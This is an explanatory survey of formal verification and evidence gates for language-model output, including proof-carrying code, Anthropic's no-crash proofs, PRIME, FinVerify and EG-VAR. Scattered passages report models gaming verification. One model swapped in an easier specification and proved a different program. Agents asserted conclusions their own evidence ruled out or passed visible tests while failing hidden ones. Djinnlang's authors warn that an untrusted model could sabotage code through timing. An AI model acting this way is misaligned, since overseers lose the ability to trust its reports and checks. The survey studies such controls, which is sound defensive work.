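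In a second test, three models translated arguments into formal logic, and all three did better when their whole output was constrained than when they reasoned freely. This fits the theory, because the grammar for these formulas allows comments, and the models could reason in those. CRANE did better still, raising Llama-3.1-8B from 39.4% to 46.3%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the sizes of these gains may not carry over to current models.

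The theorem covers only finite sets of outputs, and most programming languages allow programs of any length. A program also passes the hard computation to an interpreter. A model that can't find a route through a network in one step may still be able to write a program that calls an operator to search for one, as TGMS's plans do. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against forcing a model to give a short answer than against making it write in a restricted language.

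### Sending a proof with the program

Whoever writes a program can supply a proof that it is safe, and the checker then only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea in the 1990s as *proof-carrying code*. The argument for small languages depended on the checker having to discover why a program is safe, which is unnecessary when the program comes with a proof. This is compatible with Rice's theorem, which rules out a procedure that classifies every program correctly, because a proof checker rejects any program without a valid proof, even if it is safe.

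Until recently, proofs took too long to write for formal verification to be practical. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Language models suit proof writing because nobody has to trust them. Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that a model's invented steps do no harm, because the proof checker rejects them and the model has to try again. The checker is small enough for people to examine closely.

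In April 2026, models were still much worse at proving programs correct than at writing working code. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* compared how often successive models from OpenAI and Anthropic passed tests with how often they proved their programs correct, on 20 tasks. The gap was 75% to 95% for one company's models and 85% to 95% for the other's. Each model received the same prompts, without the elaborate support that a dedicated project can provide.

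### What the 123-library project proved

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes such a project. Working with Theorem, a formal-verification company, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, or running software on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes an input to part of a library.

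The project turned these tests into formal statements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of the test programs. Each proof shows that the compiled test program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a condition the programmer writes into the code and expects always to hold. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so no amount of testing could establish this.

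The proofs concern programs in C and similar languages, which allow unbounded loops and unrestricted memory access. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says they total about 180 million lines in the proof language Rocq. A typical test program had 18,000 machine instructions and needed about 600,000 lines of proof. While trying to prove the test programs safe, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parsing library.

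This is strong evidence against the claim that safety requires a small language, but the guarantee has definite limits:

- It doesn't cover inputs of 64 MB or more.
- It doesn't cover parts of a library that the 239 tests never reach.
- It holds for a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V processors, and most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors.
- It doesn't establish that a library's output is correct. An image decoder that always produced the wrong picture could pass.

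The restriction to RISC-V may not last. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux process on an x86 processor. Like Anthropic's project, this work verifies the compiled program, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted.

The limit on correctness also makes it misleading to compare the project's speed directly with seL4's 20 person-years. seL4's proofs establish that the kernel does what its specification requires (functional correctness), and they also cover security between applications. In August 2026, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on these proofs, completed the last part for one family of ARM processors by proving that the kernel prevents an application from learning information without authorisation. Together, these proofs establish much more than the absence of crashes. Anthropic's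 project also proved one result of this stronger kind, that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format matches the format's published specification.

### Pairing model-written code with a verifier

Comer and colleagues divide the work similarly for database programs. Suppose a model rewrites a slow query, and a developer wants to know whether the new version always gives the same answers. Their system, WHIEL, turns this into a question about a program with a single loop. A model then guesses an *invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass, so it is also true when the loop ends. The automated theorem prover Vampire checks the guess and returns feedback if the check fails. Software that uses no language model can then convert a successful result into a Lean proof.

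With GPT-5.5, WHIEL solved 73 of 86 test tasks when given up to ten minutes for each. With only one guess per task it solved 46, and the same model writing Lean proofs directly solved 20. WHIEL's tokens cost an average of $0.49 per task, compared with $2.08 for direct proofs. WHIEL will always fail on some programs because the general problem is undecidable.

The restricted language still contributed to this success. Any WHIEL program can be rewritten to have just one loop, so the model needs to find only one invariant. A proof for a language like Python may need many invariants, along with facts about how objects share memory.

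*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) goes further and stops people from writing executable code. A programmer states only the conditions that each function's output must satisfy. To specify the maximum of a list, for example, the programmer writes that the result is in the list and that no element exceeds it. Ordinary software translates these conditions into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A model then writes the function and a proof that it meets the conditions, and the verifier checks both.

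Conditions like these can leave too much open. A program that never reports anything satisfies the condition "report 'stop the drug' only if potassium is above 6.0 and the reading is recent". Djinnlang therefore requires a proof that the specification determines the output completely. If pre(x) means that x is a permitted input and q(x, o) means that output o satisfies the conditions for x, the model must prove

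pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

for all x, o₁ and o₂. It must also prove that every permitted input has at least one acceptable output. The potassium condition fails the first requirement, because reporting and staying silent are both acceptable when potassium is high and the reading is recent.

An untrusted model then cannot influence what a function returns. It still controls how long the function takes, and Henniger and colleagues warn that it could write code that is deliberately slow on some inputs. They also acknowledge that a bug in the verifier would expose users to whatever the model wrote.

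For a short program that answers one question about one record, a small language still takes less effort, since a solver can often check such a program in well under a second. Proofs make more sense for the interpreter and the operators, because developers write those once and every program relies on them. Anthropic's project took a step toward this when Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and used Verus, a verification tool for Rust, on it. If such proofs become routine, designers will be able to offer richer operators while trusting less unverified code.

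### The burden on the specification

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but people still have to decide what the specification should be. Anthropic's project reached 123 libraries partly because it avoided most of this work. The fuzz tests already existed, and "does not crash" means much the same thing for every library. Specifying what each library should compute would have taken far more thought.

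People who use models to write proofs now find the specifications harder than the proofs. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that Claude produced proofs about cryptographic protocols with little human help, but that writing the definitions and statements readers have to trust took more effort. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the same point about a developer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software library and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. They regard this as an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the library is correct.

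A model may also choose a specification because it is easy to prove. In *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, was asked to translate ten small Python functions into a verification language, write specifications and prove them. It succeeded with nine but failed on a simple sorting function after ten attempts. When it couldn't prove a complex condition, it fell back on the simplest one available. To verify a function that adds up a list, it eventually replaced the loop with a different method, so the program it proved differed from the original Python.

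Errors can also lie outside what a proof covers. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a zlib implementation verified in Lean. According to jmason.ie's post of the same name (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the verified code. The fuzzing found two bugs elsewhere, including a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the software that runs compiled Lean programs.

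Henniger and colleagues consider the objection that writing specifications instead of programs just moves the mistakes. They agree that mistakes will remain, but argue that a verifier can catch contradictions between parts of a specification, so programmers should state the same requirement in several ways. In the potassium example, if somebody enters 70 days instead of 7, the specification is still complete and consistent, and a model could prove that program E meets it. But if the programmer has also written that a reading from 40 days ago supports no conclusion, no output satisfies both statements for a potassium of 6.1, and Djinnlang rejects the specification before the model's code can run.

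## Refusing conclusions that the recorded checks do not justify

Program D, which ignores the age of the potassium reading, passes both a whitelist and a type check, because `report` accepts any true-or-false value as its condition. Neither mechanism makes the conclusion depend on the checks that the written rule requires. Running the program again wouldn't expose the fault, because 6.1 is above 6.0.

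Mistakes like this seem to be far more common than bad arithmetic. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 190 wrong answers from financial agents by their earliest cause. In 145 cases the agent's evidence was missing, wrong or unsupported, and in 32 the agent used the wrong definition, formula or interpretation. Arithmetic or accounting errors caused only two. Nobody checked the model's labels, but mislabelling is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

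An *evidence gate* takes the final decision to report away from the model. In PRIME, a system by Khosravi and Huo, an agent requests checks one at a time. Separate software, the *runtime*, runs them, records the results and rejects any conclusion that those results don't justify. Other systems also require recorded evidence, including EG-VAR, which requires a machine-checked proof. PRIME differs in using the same rules to decide what the agent may report and to suggest what it should check next.

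### Routes, ledger and gate

PRIME's rules and records have four elements:

- **Graded conclusions.** These run from weak to strong, for example from "the report has a description" to "the report is ready for investigation".
- **Atoms.** An atom is a yes-or-no condition that a check can settle, such as "a severity rating exists".
- **Evidence routes.** A route is a set of atoms, each with a required value, that together justify a conclusion. One conclusion can have several routes.
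- **The ledger.** It marks each atom as true, false or unknown. Every atom starts as unknown, and only a recorded check can change it.

A route *holds* when the ledger gives every atom in it the required value. An unknown atom therefore blocks a route until somebody checks it. If z is the ledger, the authorisation rule is

Auth(z) = { c : a route to c, or to a stronger conclusion, holds in z }.

Stronger conclusions count because a report that is ready for investigation must also have a description.

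A review then runs as follows:

1. A person or a model writes the routes without seeing any of the record's values. The runtime checks their structure, stores a cryptographic fingerprint of them, and only then allows checks. The agent therefore can't relax a requirement after failing it.
2. The agent requests checks, up to a fixed budget, and the runtime enters each result in the ledger.
3. When the agent asks to report a conclusion, the gate refuses unless the conclusion is in Auth(z).
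4. If the agent stops without an accepted request, the runtime reports the strongest authorised conclusion, or abstains if there is none.
5. Fixed templates turn the result into text, so the agent's own prose never reaches the user.

In the potassium example, "stop the drug" would have a single route with two atoms, "potassium is above 6.0" and "the reading is at most 7 days old". Program D establishes only the first, so the gate refuses its report. If the runtime then checks the date, the second atom evaluates to false and the system abstains.

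### A security report with two routes

Khosravi and Huo's hypothetical vulnerability report can qualify as "ready for investigation" by two routes, both of which require a description. The first also requires a severity rating and a curator-reviewed advisory, while the second also requires a reference to a published advisory and its web address.

Suppose the agent starts with the description and the curator's review, and finds the review missing. The table shows the ledger from that point on.

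| After checking | Description | Severity | Curator's review | Reference | Address | Strongest authorised conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | none |
| Description | true | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | has a description |
| Curator's review | true | unknown | false | unknown | unknown | has a description |
| Reference | true | unknown | false | true | unknown | has a description |
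| Address | true | unknown | false | true | true | ready for investigation |

After the failed review, the gate stops the agent from accepting the report. But the agent can still settle for "has a description" even though route 2 might succeed. Khosravi and Huo call this a *missed conclusion*, and a gate that only refuses conclusions can't prevent it.

PRIME's *guidance* deals with missed conclusions. A route is *live* if no check has ruled it out. At each step, the runtime finds the strongest conclusion that has a live route within the remaining budget, picks the live route to it that uses the least budget, and lists that route's open atoms for the agent. Here it lists the reference and the address, but not the severity rating, because route 1 has already failed. If the agent now requests to report "has a description", the runtime holds the request. If the agent tries to stop, the runtime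 shows it the open checks, up to three times.

The agent can still ignore the advice. If *completion* is switched on, the runtime then runs the remaining checks itself, except those that need a judgement from a model or a person.

### What PRIME guarantees

Khosravi and Huo prove that the final ledger authorises every conclusion PRIME reports, whatever the agent does. PRIME can report a conclusion only by accepting a request, after testing it against the current ledger, or by making a final statement, which it takes from the authorised set. Neither method depends on the model, the prompt or the budget. An auditor with the routes and the ledger can repeat the test without trusting the agent.

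An authorised conclusion may still be false. It is authorised if the recorded checks complete a route, and true if the actual facts justify it under the standard that the organisation intended. A second theorem limits how often the two can differ:

P(the user sees an unjustified conclusion) ≤ P(wrong rules) + P(wrong observation).

Suppose the user sees an unjustified conclusion even though every recorded observation is correct. The gate let the conclusion through, so the true facts satisfied some route. That route must be too weak, which makes it a wrong rule. An example is Program E, which has 70 days where it should have 7. A wrong observation, by contrast, would be a potassium of 5.1 that the laboratory entered as 6.1.

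The bound assumes that the runtime records results faithfully and that the templates state only authorised conclusions. The bound is useful because an organisation can test its rules and its observations separately.

A third theorem, on missed conclusions, shows when PRIME with completion reports the strongest justified conclusion. It assumes that the rules are correct, every check is exact, and the system has the location of each piece of evidence. It also assumes that when the agent stops, enough budget remains to make one call for each check still open on the routes to that conclusion and to every stronger one.

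That can be more than the cheapest route costs. Take three conclusions and five conditions, of which only condition 2 is false:

| Conclusion | Routes |
|---|---|
| Strong | 1, 5 and 2 |
| Medium | 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 |
| Weak | 1, or 3 |

PRIME tries to establish the strong conclusion first and uses three calls to find that condition 2 fails. After that, only conditions 3 and 4 together can justify the medium conclusion. With a limit of three or four calls, PRIME can't check both, so it reports the weak conclusion. With five, it reaches the medium one. Checking only conditions 3 and 4 would have taken two calls, but PRIME couldn't predict at the start that the strong conclusion would fail.

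### The 480-task experiment

In the main experiment, each of the 480 public-record tasks has three graded conclusions. An agent scores 33.3, 66.7 or 100 for the weakest, middle or strongest conclusion if the source record supports it, and 0 otherwise. Many records support only weaker conclusions and 84 support none, so the highest possible average is 59.2.

In the table, a conclusion is "unsupported" if the full source record doesn't justify it. A conclusion is "premature" if the agent had not recorded a complete route to it, even if the full source record would have justified it, so the premature count includes lucky guesses.

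| Agent | Unsupported | Premature | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 13.0% | 56.9% | 17.9 |
| Agent shown the rules and its own ledger | 26.7% | 28.3% | 38.0 |
| Gate alone | 0% | 0% | 30.1 |
| Gate and guidance | 0% | 0% | 45.5 |
| Gate, guidance and completion | 0% | 0% | 59.2 |

Showing the agent the rules doubled its rate of unsupported conclusions, mainly because it reported conclusions more often. In tasks that supported a conclusion, the agent reached one 59% of the time without the rules and 99% of the time with them. In 67 tasks, the agent that had seen the rules reported a conclusion even though every route in its own ledger had a failed check. This is good evidence that putting rules in a prompt doesn't enforce them, at least for Qwen2.5-32B.

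The theorems guarantee the zeros, because the gate applies the same rules as the scoring standard and the checks return the same values that the scorer uses. Any other figure would have meant a bug in the software. The 26.7% also depends on how Khosravi and Huo built the tasks. In 199 of them, they set a requirement that the record fails, and some of these requirements are artificial, such as a true-or-false review flag that must equal "True-alt". The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often agents overclaim in ordinary work.

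The scores are more informative because they measure how much the gate reduces performance. The gate alone lowered the average score from 38.0 to 30.1 because the agent often stopped at the first conclusion the gate permitted. Khosravi and Huo also tried a gate that recognised only the strongest conclusion and otherwise abstained. It scored 8.1, so most of the useful output depended on allowing weaker conclusions.

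They also calculated that a filter that rejects a finished answer and lets the agent answer again would have scored at most 43.5, even with a perfect checker and unlimited retries. Such a filter can change the agent's answer, but it can't add evidence that the agent never gathered.

A simple script that worked through the cheapest open routes, with no language model, also scored 59.2. An organisation whose evidence sits in known fields therefore doesn't need an agent for this kind of review. The agent is more useful when it has to find the evidence. When the tasks had three candidate fields for each condition, PRIME without completion scored 51.5 on the tightest budget, while a script that tried the fields in a fixed order scored 40.3. With twice that budget, the script reached 58.5, and PRIME fell to 48.8 because its agent stopped early.

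The other models, all small and open-weight, gave similar results in most respects. The gate reduced unsupported conclusions to zero for each of them, again by design.

| Model | Unsupported, informed agent without gate | Score, gate alone | Score, with guidance | Score, with completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.7% | 30.1 | 45.5 | 59.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 17.7% | 26.9 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
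| Mistral-Small-24B | 19.4% | 29.3 | 36.6 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% | 24.7 | 26.1 | not reported |

Qwen2.5-7B looks safe without a gate only because it almost never answered, reaching a conclusion in 3.8% of the tasks that supported one. Guidance from the runtime helped gpt-oss-20b a great deal but Mistral-Small-24B much less, because the Mistral agent tended to stop early regardless. Khosravi and Huo didn't test a frontier model on these tasks.

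### Rival systems on the same tasks

Khosravi and Huo adapted five other systems to their tasks and gave each one the same rules, checks and budget. AgentSpec enforces rules on an agent's actions. It can end the episode when the agent breaks a rule, or return the violation and let the agent try again. ResearchLoop starts with the weakest conclusion and works upwards, accepting each one only when its evidence is complete. In *Proof-or-Stop*, Huang, Hsia and colleagues (2026) built a system for coding agents that moves work to its next stage only on recorded evidence. GLEAN has a model judge the finished run and estimate the probability that its conclusion is correct.

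*HESP* (2026), which investigates security alerts, keeps a score for each possible cause. It accepts a verdict once the leading cause scores 0.8 or higher and at least one current observation supports it. In the adapted version, the score is a probability that the controller calculates from earlier tasks.

| System | Unsupported | Premature | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, ending the episode | 0% | 0% | 38.7 |
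| AgentSpec, trying again | 0% | 0% | 40.1 |
| ResearchLoop | 0% | 0% | 47.7 |
| Proof-or-Stop | 0% | 0% | 52.0 |
| GLEAN | 14.4% | 14.6% | 35.0 |
| HESP | 0% | 11.7% | 59.2 |
| PRIME with guidance | 0% | 0% | 45.5 |
| PRIME with completion | 0% | 0% | 59.2 |

Any gate that applies the right rules to the recorded checks will let through no unsupported conclusions here, so PRIME has no advantage in blocking them. Proof-or-Stop's guidance led the agent to gather more evidence than PRIME's did, although it used about twice as many model calls. PRIME's gain over Proof-or-Stop comes from completion, which Proof-or-Stop lacks. The comparison used reimplementations, and the original systems might have done better or worse.

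HESP's result raises the question of whether a conclusion needs proof or only a high probability. HESP matched PRIME's score, but in 11.7% of tasks it reported a conclusion before its checks had established it. All of these conclusions were correct, because the earlier tasks predicted the new ones well. When Khosravi and Huo replaced the learned probabilities with uniform ones, HESP reported unsupported conclusions in 5.0% of tasks. Raising the probability threshold to 0.9 removed the premature conclusions but required more checks, and at 0.99 HESP never reached a conclusion. A threshold works well as long as new cases resemble old ones. PRIME doesn't depend on that resemblance, but it may have to run checks whose results are easy to predict.

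### When a model judges the evidence

In the main experiment, software settled every atom by reading a field. Many real requirements concern free text, so Khosravi and Huo built 240 tasks in which the model had to judge a passage. For example, it might have to decide whether a clinical trial's eligibility criteria restrict enrolment to adults. The runtime accepted a judgement only if the model had opened the text and supplied an exact quotation from it. The scorer compared the conclusions with structured registry fields that the agent couldn't see.

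| Agent | Unsupported | Accepted judgements that were wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed agent without gate | 4.2% | 9.5% | 58.5 |
| Gate alone | 1.7% | 13.2% | 47.4 |
| Gate and guidance | 4.6% | 10.1% | 57.5 |
| Gate, guidance and second judgement | 0.8% | 2.7% | 55.1 |

With guidance, the gated agent was no safer than the ungated one. Guidance required more judgements from the model, about a tenth of them were wrong, and the gate accepted the wrong ones as facts. Every unsupported conclusion from the guided agent rested on at least one wrong judgement, the error covered by the "wrong observation" term in the second theorem. Requiring a quotation didn't prevent this, because a model can copy a sentence accurately and still misread it.

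For the second judgement, the same model read the passage again in a fresh context. The runtime recorded the judgement only if the two answers agreed. This cut the number of tasks with unsupported conclusions from 11 to 2, and both remaining cases involved product names that differed between the text and the registry. The second reading blocked 19 wrong judgements and 46 correct ones. The average score fell by only 2.4 points, partly because PRIME could still report a weaker conclusion after each refusal.

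### A real regulation

The most realistic test used US rules on when the organisers of a clinical trial must publish its results. Qwen2.5-32B read parts of the regulation and wrote candidate routes to three conclusions: that a trial must report results, that the results are due, and that the organisers submitted them late. Khosravi and Huo compared the candidates with an independent public tracker on 600 registrations. The best early candidate agreed with the tracker on 42.0% of them, and a revision that the model wrote after seeing 12 disagreements agreed on 71.0%. Khosravi and Huo then froze the revision, applied it to 1,999 new registrations, and ran the agents on 600 of those.

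| Policy, 600 registrations | Stronger than the tracker's verdict | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Informed agent without gate | 0.0% | 31.2 |
| PRIME without completion | 0.3% | 32.3 |
| PRIME with completion | 3.2% | 47.7 |

The ungated agent made no errors by this measure, largely because it stopped at weak conclusions. The scoring treats "must report results" as correct for every trial the tracker follows, so an agent that stops there can't be marked wrong. Completion carried out the remaining checks and reached stronger conclusions, some of which the model-written rules authorised by mistake. This raised both the score and the number of errors. Whether the higher score justifies the extra errors depends on how harmful it is to wrongly accuse an organiser of lateness.

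Most of these errors arose because the model's rules omitted deadline extensions, and the gate enforced those incomplete rules. A script that applied the same routes to all 1,999 registrations reached 70 unsupported conclusions. In 55 of those cases, somebody had filed a certification of the kind that can extend the deadline.

Claude, working as a coding assistant, wrote a second set of rules that erred less often than Qwen's, giving 1.8% of registrations an unsupported conclusion. But Claude's rules reached a conclusion for only 26.3% of registrations, compared with 92.4% for Qwen's. The tracker uses the same registry and isn't a legal authority, so the rates of unsupported conclusions measure disagreement with another interpretation of the regulation.

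### Gates that other researchers have tested

Scoring a gate against answers that its own rules did not produce is a harder test. In FinVerify, a language model extracts the figures behind a financial claim, with their periods, units and exact quotations. Twenty fixed functions then check them. The system accepts a claim if every applicable check passes, rejects it if a check proves a violation, and otherwise abstains. On answers from financial agents, 76.7% of the claims it accepted were correct, compared with 56.4% of those accepted by a language model acting as judge. Guan and colleagues designed the checks after studying errors in the same dataset, so the percentage might be lower on new data.

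FinVerify could compare a second set of answers with facts that companies had filed with the US financial regulator, and 99.8% of accepted claims were correct. Those filings give each figure's meaning, period and unit in machine-readable form, and often show which figures add up to which totals. Evidence quality probably explains much of the difference between the two results, which is consistent with PRIME's trouble with free text.

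*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks claims drawn from brain scans. A model first writes an analysis plan, which the system locks before computing any results. The system then uses five fixed tests to decide whether a finding is fit to report. The tests cover the number of analyses tried, differences between scanners or sites, sample size, sensitivity to analysis choices, and replication in a second group of people.

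CONFIRM accepted at most 3% of 150 deliberately flawed claims, while four other methods accepted 23% to 38%. Language-model judges were especially poor at spotting results that came from comparing different scanning sites, even when they were given the evidence. But the flaws closely match CONFIRM's gates, so it should do well on this test. Against published literature, a more independent standard, its strictest setting accepted two of 19 unsupported claims (11%), and a direct language-model judge accepted four.

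The same setting withheld 59% of the claims that the literature supports. Withholding many of them may have been correct, because 87% of the withheld claims failed to replicate in the second group. A published finding can be wrong, or the second group can be too small to show a real effect, and CONFIRM's figures don't show which happened more often.

Gates can also control when an agent may declare its work finished. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) requires a certificate that links each part of the answer to recorded evidence and names the calculation that produced it. A verifier checks that the evidence concerns the right entity and dates, then repeats the calculation. From 66 incomplete starting points, agents with this gate never finished prematurely, while agents under an existing controller did so 40 times. The gated agents also completed 97 of 132 tasks with proper support, compared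 with 92 for the existing controller. All the tasks were synthetic, and Liu says the certificate shows that the record supports the answer, but not that the answer is true.

Huang and colleagues measured how often a coding agent's work passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. This happened in 31 of 1,800 runs with a simple loop, 14 of 1,800 with an added reviewer, and 2 of 1,800 when the agent could not continue until the review passed. Enforcing the review seems to matter more than just having one, although the experiment covered only 24 tasks and one family of models.

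Two studies of customer-service agents on τ²-bench tested gates that block actions, such as cancelling a ticket, rather than conclusions. These gates must also check whether the evidence permits the next step. The studies reached different results. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used four gates, written as ordinary code, that read the airline's database before each change. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. GPT-5.2's rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% in a smaller test that was not repeated.

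Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, used a language model to verify each change and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes across 2,160 conversations. The verifier read only the first 800 characters of each message. In one case the order's status appeared at character 950, so the verifier rejected a valid change five times and the system ended the conversation. Im didn't measure how many failures this limit caused. The two studies differ in other ways too, but their results suggest that a gate should read the original records where it can.

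Ordinary code can also be wrong. One gate by Reddy and colleagues stopped 161 cancellations, all correctly, but their baggage gate rejected 42 changes, 40 of which were part of the correct solution. *Bounded Loops* (2026) recommends testing a gate on faults that its author didn't write, because authors tend to document where their gate is too permissive and overlook where it is too strict.

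## Deriving a conclusion from recorded data by proof

PRIME requires someone to list, before a review starts, the checks that justify each conclusion. This is manageable when a review has three possible outcomes, but a single table of country populations can support thousands of claims, and nobody will list the checks for each one. A proof checker can cover these claims with a short list of general rules, because a model can combine the rules in any way and the checker confirms every step.

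### A whitelist of inference steps

In the proof checker Lean, a small component called the *kernel* checks each step of a proof against fixed rules. A proof may also use *axioms*, which are statements the kernel accepts without proof. The rules and axioms together act as a whitelist, so the kernel rejects any conclusion that can't be derived from them, however persuasive a model's argument for it is.

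In simplified notation, the potassium example needs three axioms:

```
value : potassium = 6.1
age   : age_in_days = 40
rule  : potassium > 6.0  →  age_in_days ≤ 7  →  stop_the_drug
```

The arrows mean that using `rule` to conclude `stop_the_drug` requires proving both conditions. It is easy to prove that 6.1 is above 6.0, but impossible to prove that 40 is at most 7, so no proof of `stop_the_drug` exists. Program D reached its conclusion by leaving out the age of the reading, which a proof from these axioms must include.

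Anyone who can add axioms can get around this. A fourth axiom stating `stop_the_drug` would give a one-line proof that the kernel would accept. The list of axioms therefore has to be closed, and somebody has to check which ones a finished proof uses, which Lean can print. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends its strictest checks for them.

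The kernel is a trusted component, but it can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different people, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner has also built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

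These methods work best when the statement is self-contained. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). They confirmed that the formal statement was right, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it needs no facts from outside mathematics.

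The formal statement also came from other people. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) published it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* the year before the proof existed, so it wasn't written to fit the proof. Other formal statements need more care. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post also reports that OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its AI-generated theorems, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem.

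### From table cells to facts in EG-VAR

Logical axioms alone can't establish a fact about the world, such as a patient's potassium level. Proving one requires recorded data as extra axioms, so a system has to control where those axioms come from. It also has to define what the data mean, because the number 78 in a cell isn't a fact about anything without that definition.

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes EG-VAR, a system that answers questions about tables and proves each answer in Lean. Its tools are a fixed set of operations, such as looking up a cell or adding a column. The runtime, which is ordinary software, carries out these operations, marks each result as *attested*, and records the query and table it came from. A model can request an operation but can't create an attested result itself.

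An attested result describes only what the table stores, for example that a certain row has "cleopatra" in its "name" column. EG-VAR uses *lifts* to turn this into a claim about a crater. A lift is an axiom, written in advance for one table, that states which stored facts establish which facts about the world.

The central rule, `mkVerified`, creates verified evidence for a claim only from an attested result that supports the claim. The list of permitted axioms also allows a proof to start from stored facts that the runtime has entered as axioms and reach the claim through a lift, so Ren slightly overstates the case in calling `mkVerified` the only way to create such evidence. Every proof needs something that only the runtime can supply.

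Evidence also has a grade: verified, supported, plausible or speculative. A proof can lower a grade, for instance because the data are out of date, but it can't raise one, so a conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise. If a model guesses that a column is in kilometres, the guess is graded plausible at best, and so is any conclusion that depends on it.

### One question from start to finish

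One of the test questions is "Which crater has the largest diameter?" Before EG-VAR can answer, the question needs a formal *goal*. In simplified form, this one is:

```
find  e, v
with  verified evidence for  ArgmaxWhere("diameter (km)", all rows, e, v)
```

`ArgmaxWhere` means that e has the largest value in the column and that this value is v. EG-VAR then works as follows:

1. The model asks for the row with the largest value in the column "diameter (km)", and for that row's entry in the column "name".
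2. The runtime searches the table and attests the result, which is "cleopatra" and 78.
3. EG-VAR reads this result as two stored facts. Row r holds the largest diameter, 78, and the name in row r is "cleopatra".
4. A lift for this table states that if row r holds the largest value in a column, and the name in row r is e, then e has the largest value. Applied to the two stored facts, it gives verified evidence that Cleopatra has the largest diameter.
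5. The model writes a short proof that names "cleopatra" as e, 78 as v, and the lift as the justification. The kernel accepts it, and EG-VAR takes its answer, "cleopatra", from the proof.

If the model had named a different crater in step 5, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because row r has no attested cell with that name.

The same lift works for questions about any numeric column in this table. It also contains the main human judgement, that the "name" column identifies the craters. If that column instead named the astronomers who discovered the craters, the proof would still succeed, but the answer would be wrong.

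Some proofs combine several results. One question is how many more executions, in person and in effigy, the Inquisition's tribunal in Córdoba carried out than the one in Valencia. The model makes four requests, which return 17, 19, 2 and 0. Its proof has to include verified evidence for all four numbers and show that (17 + 19) − (2 + 0) = 34.

### Permitted axioms and abstention

A finished proof may depend on axioms from only four groups: EG-VAR's fixed library of about 1,000 lines, Lean's three standard axioms, the results the runtime has entered, and the lifts for the table in question. Models write text only for fixed places in the Lean file, where they can't declare axioms. A separate script lists the axioms a proof uses and fails the proof if it finds any outside these groups. An outside auditor can run the same script without a language model.

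Ren proves that if a verified answer passes this check, every result from the table comes from a recorded tool call, and every other axiom belongs to one of the remaining groups. A second theorem states that every step follows by Lean's rules. Neither theorem depends on which model writes the proof, but both assume that the tools, the lifts and the library are correct.

When the kernel rejects a proof, the model receives the error message and may try again or request more data, up to a fixed number of steps. If no proof succeeds, EG-VAR abstains. It also abstains when a table has no suitable lift, because the model then cannot derive the claim from the stored cells. In one such case, EG-VAR abstained, while a model with ordinary tools substituted a related operation and happened to get the right answer.

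### Results on 120 table questions

Ren tested EG-VAR with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 120 questions about tables from the TableBench benchmark. The formal goals were prepared in advance for the main comparison, but in a further test the model had to translate each question into a goal itself.

| System | Correct answers out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Model with the table but no tools | 107 |
| Model with all the tools | 113 |
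| Model with the same tools as EG-VAR | 114 |
| EG-VAR, goals written in advance | 120 |
| EG-VAR, model writes the goals | 101 |

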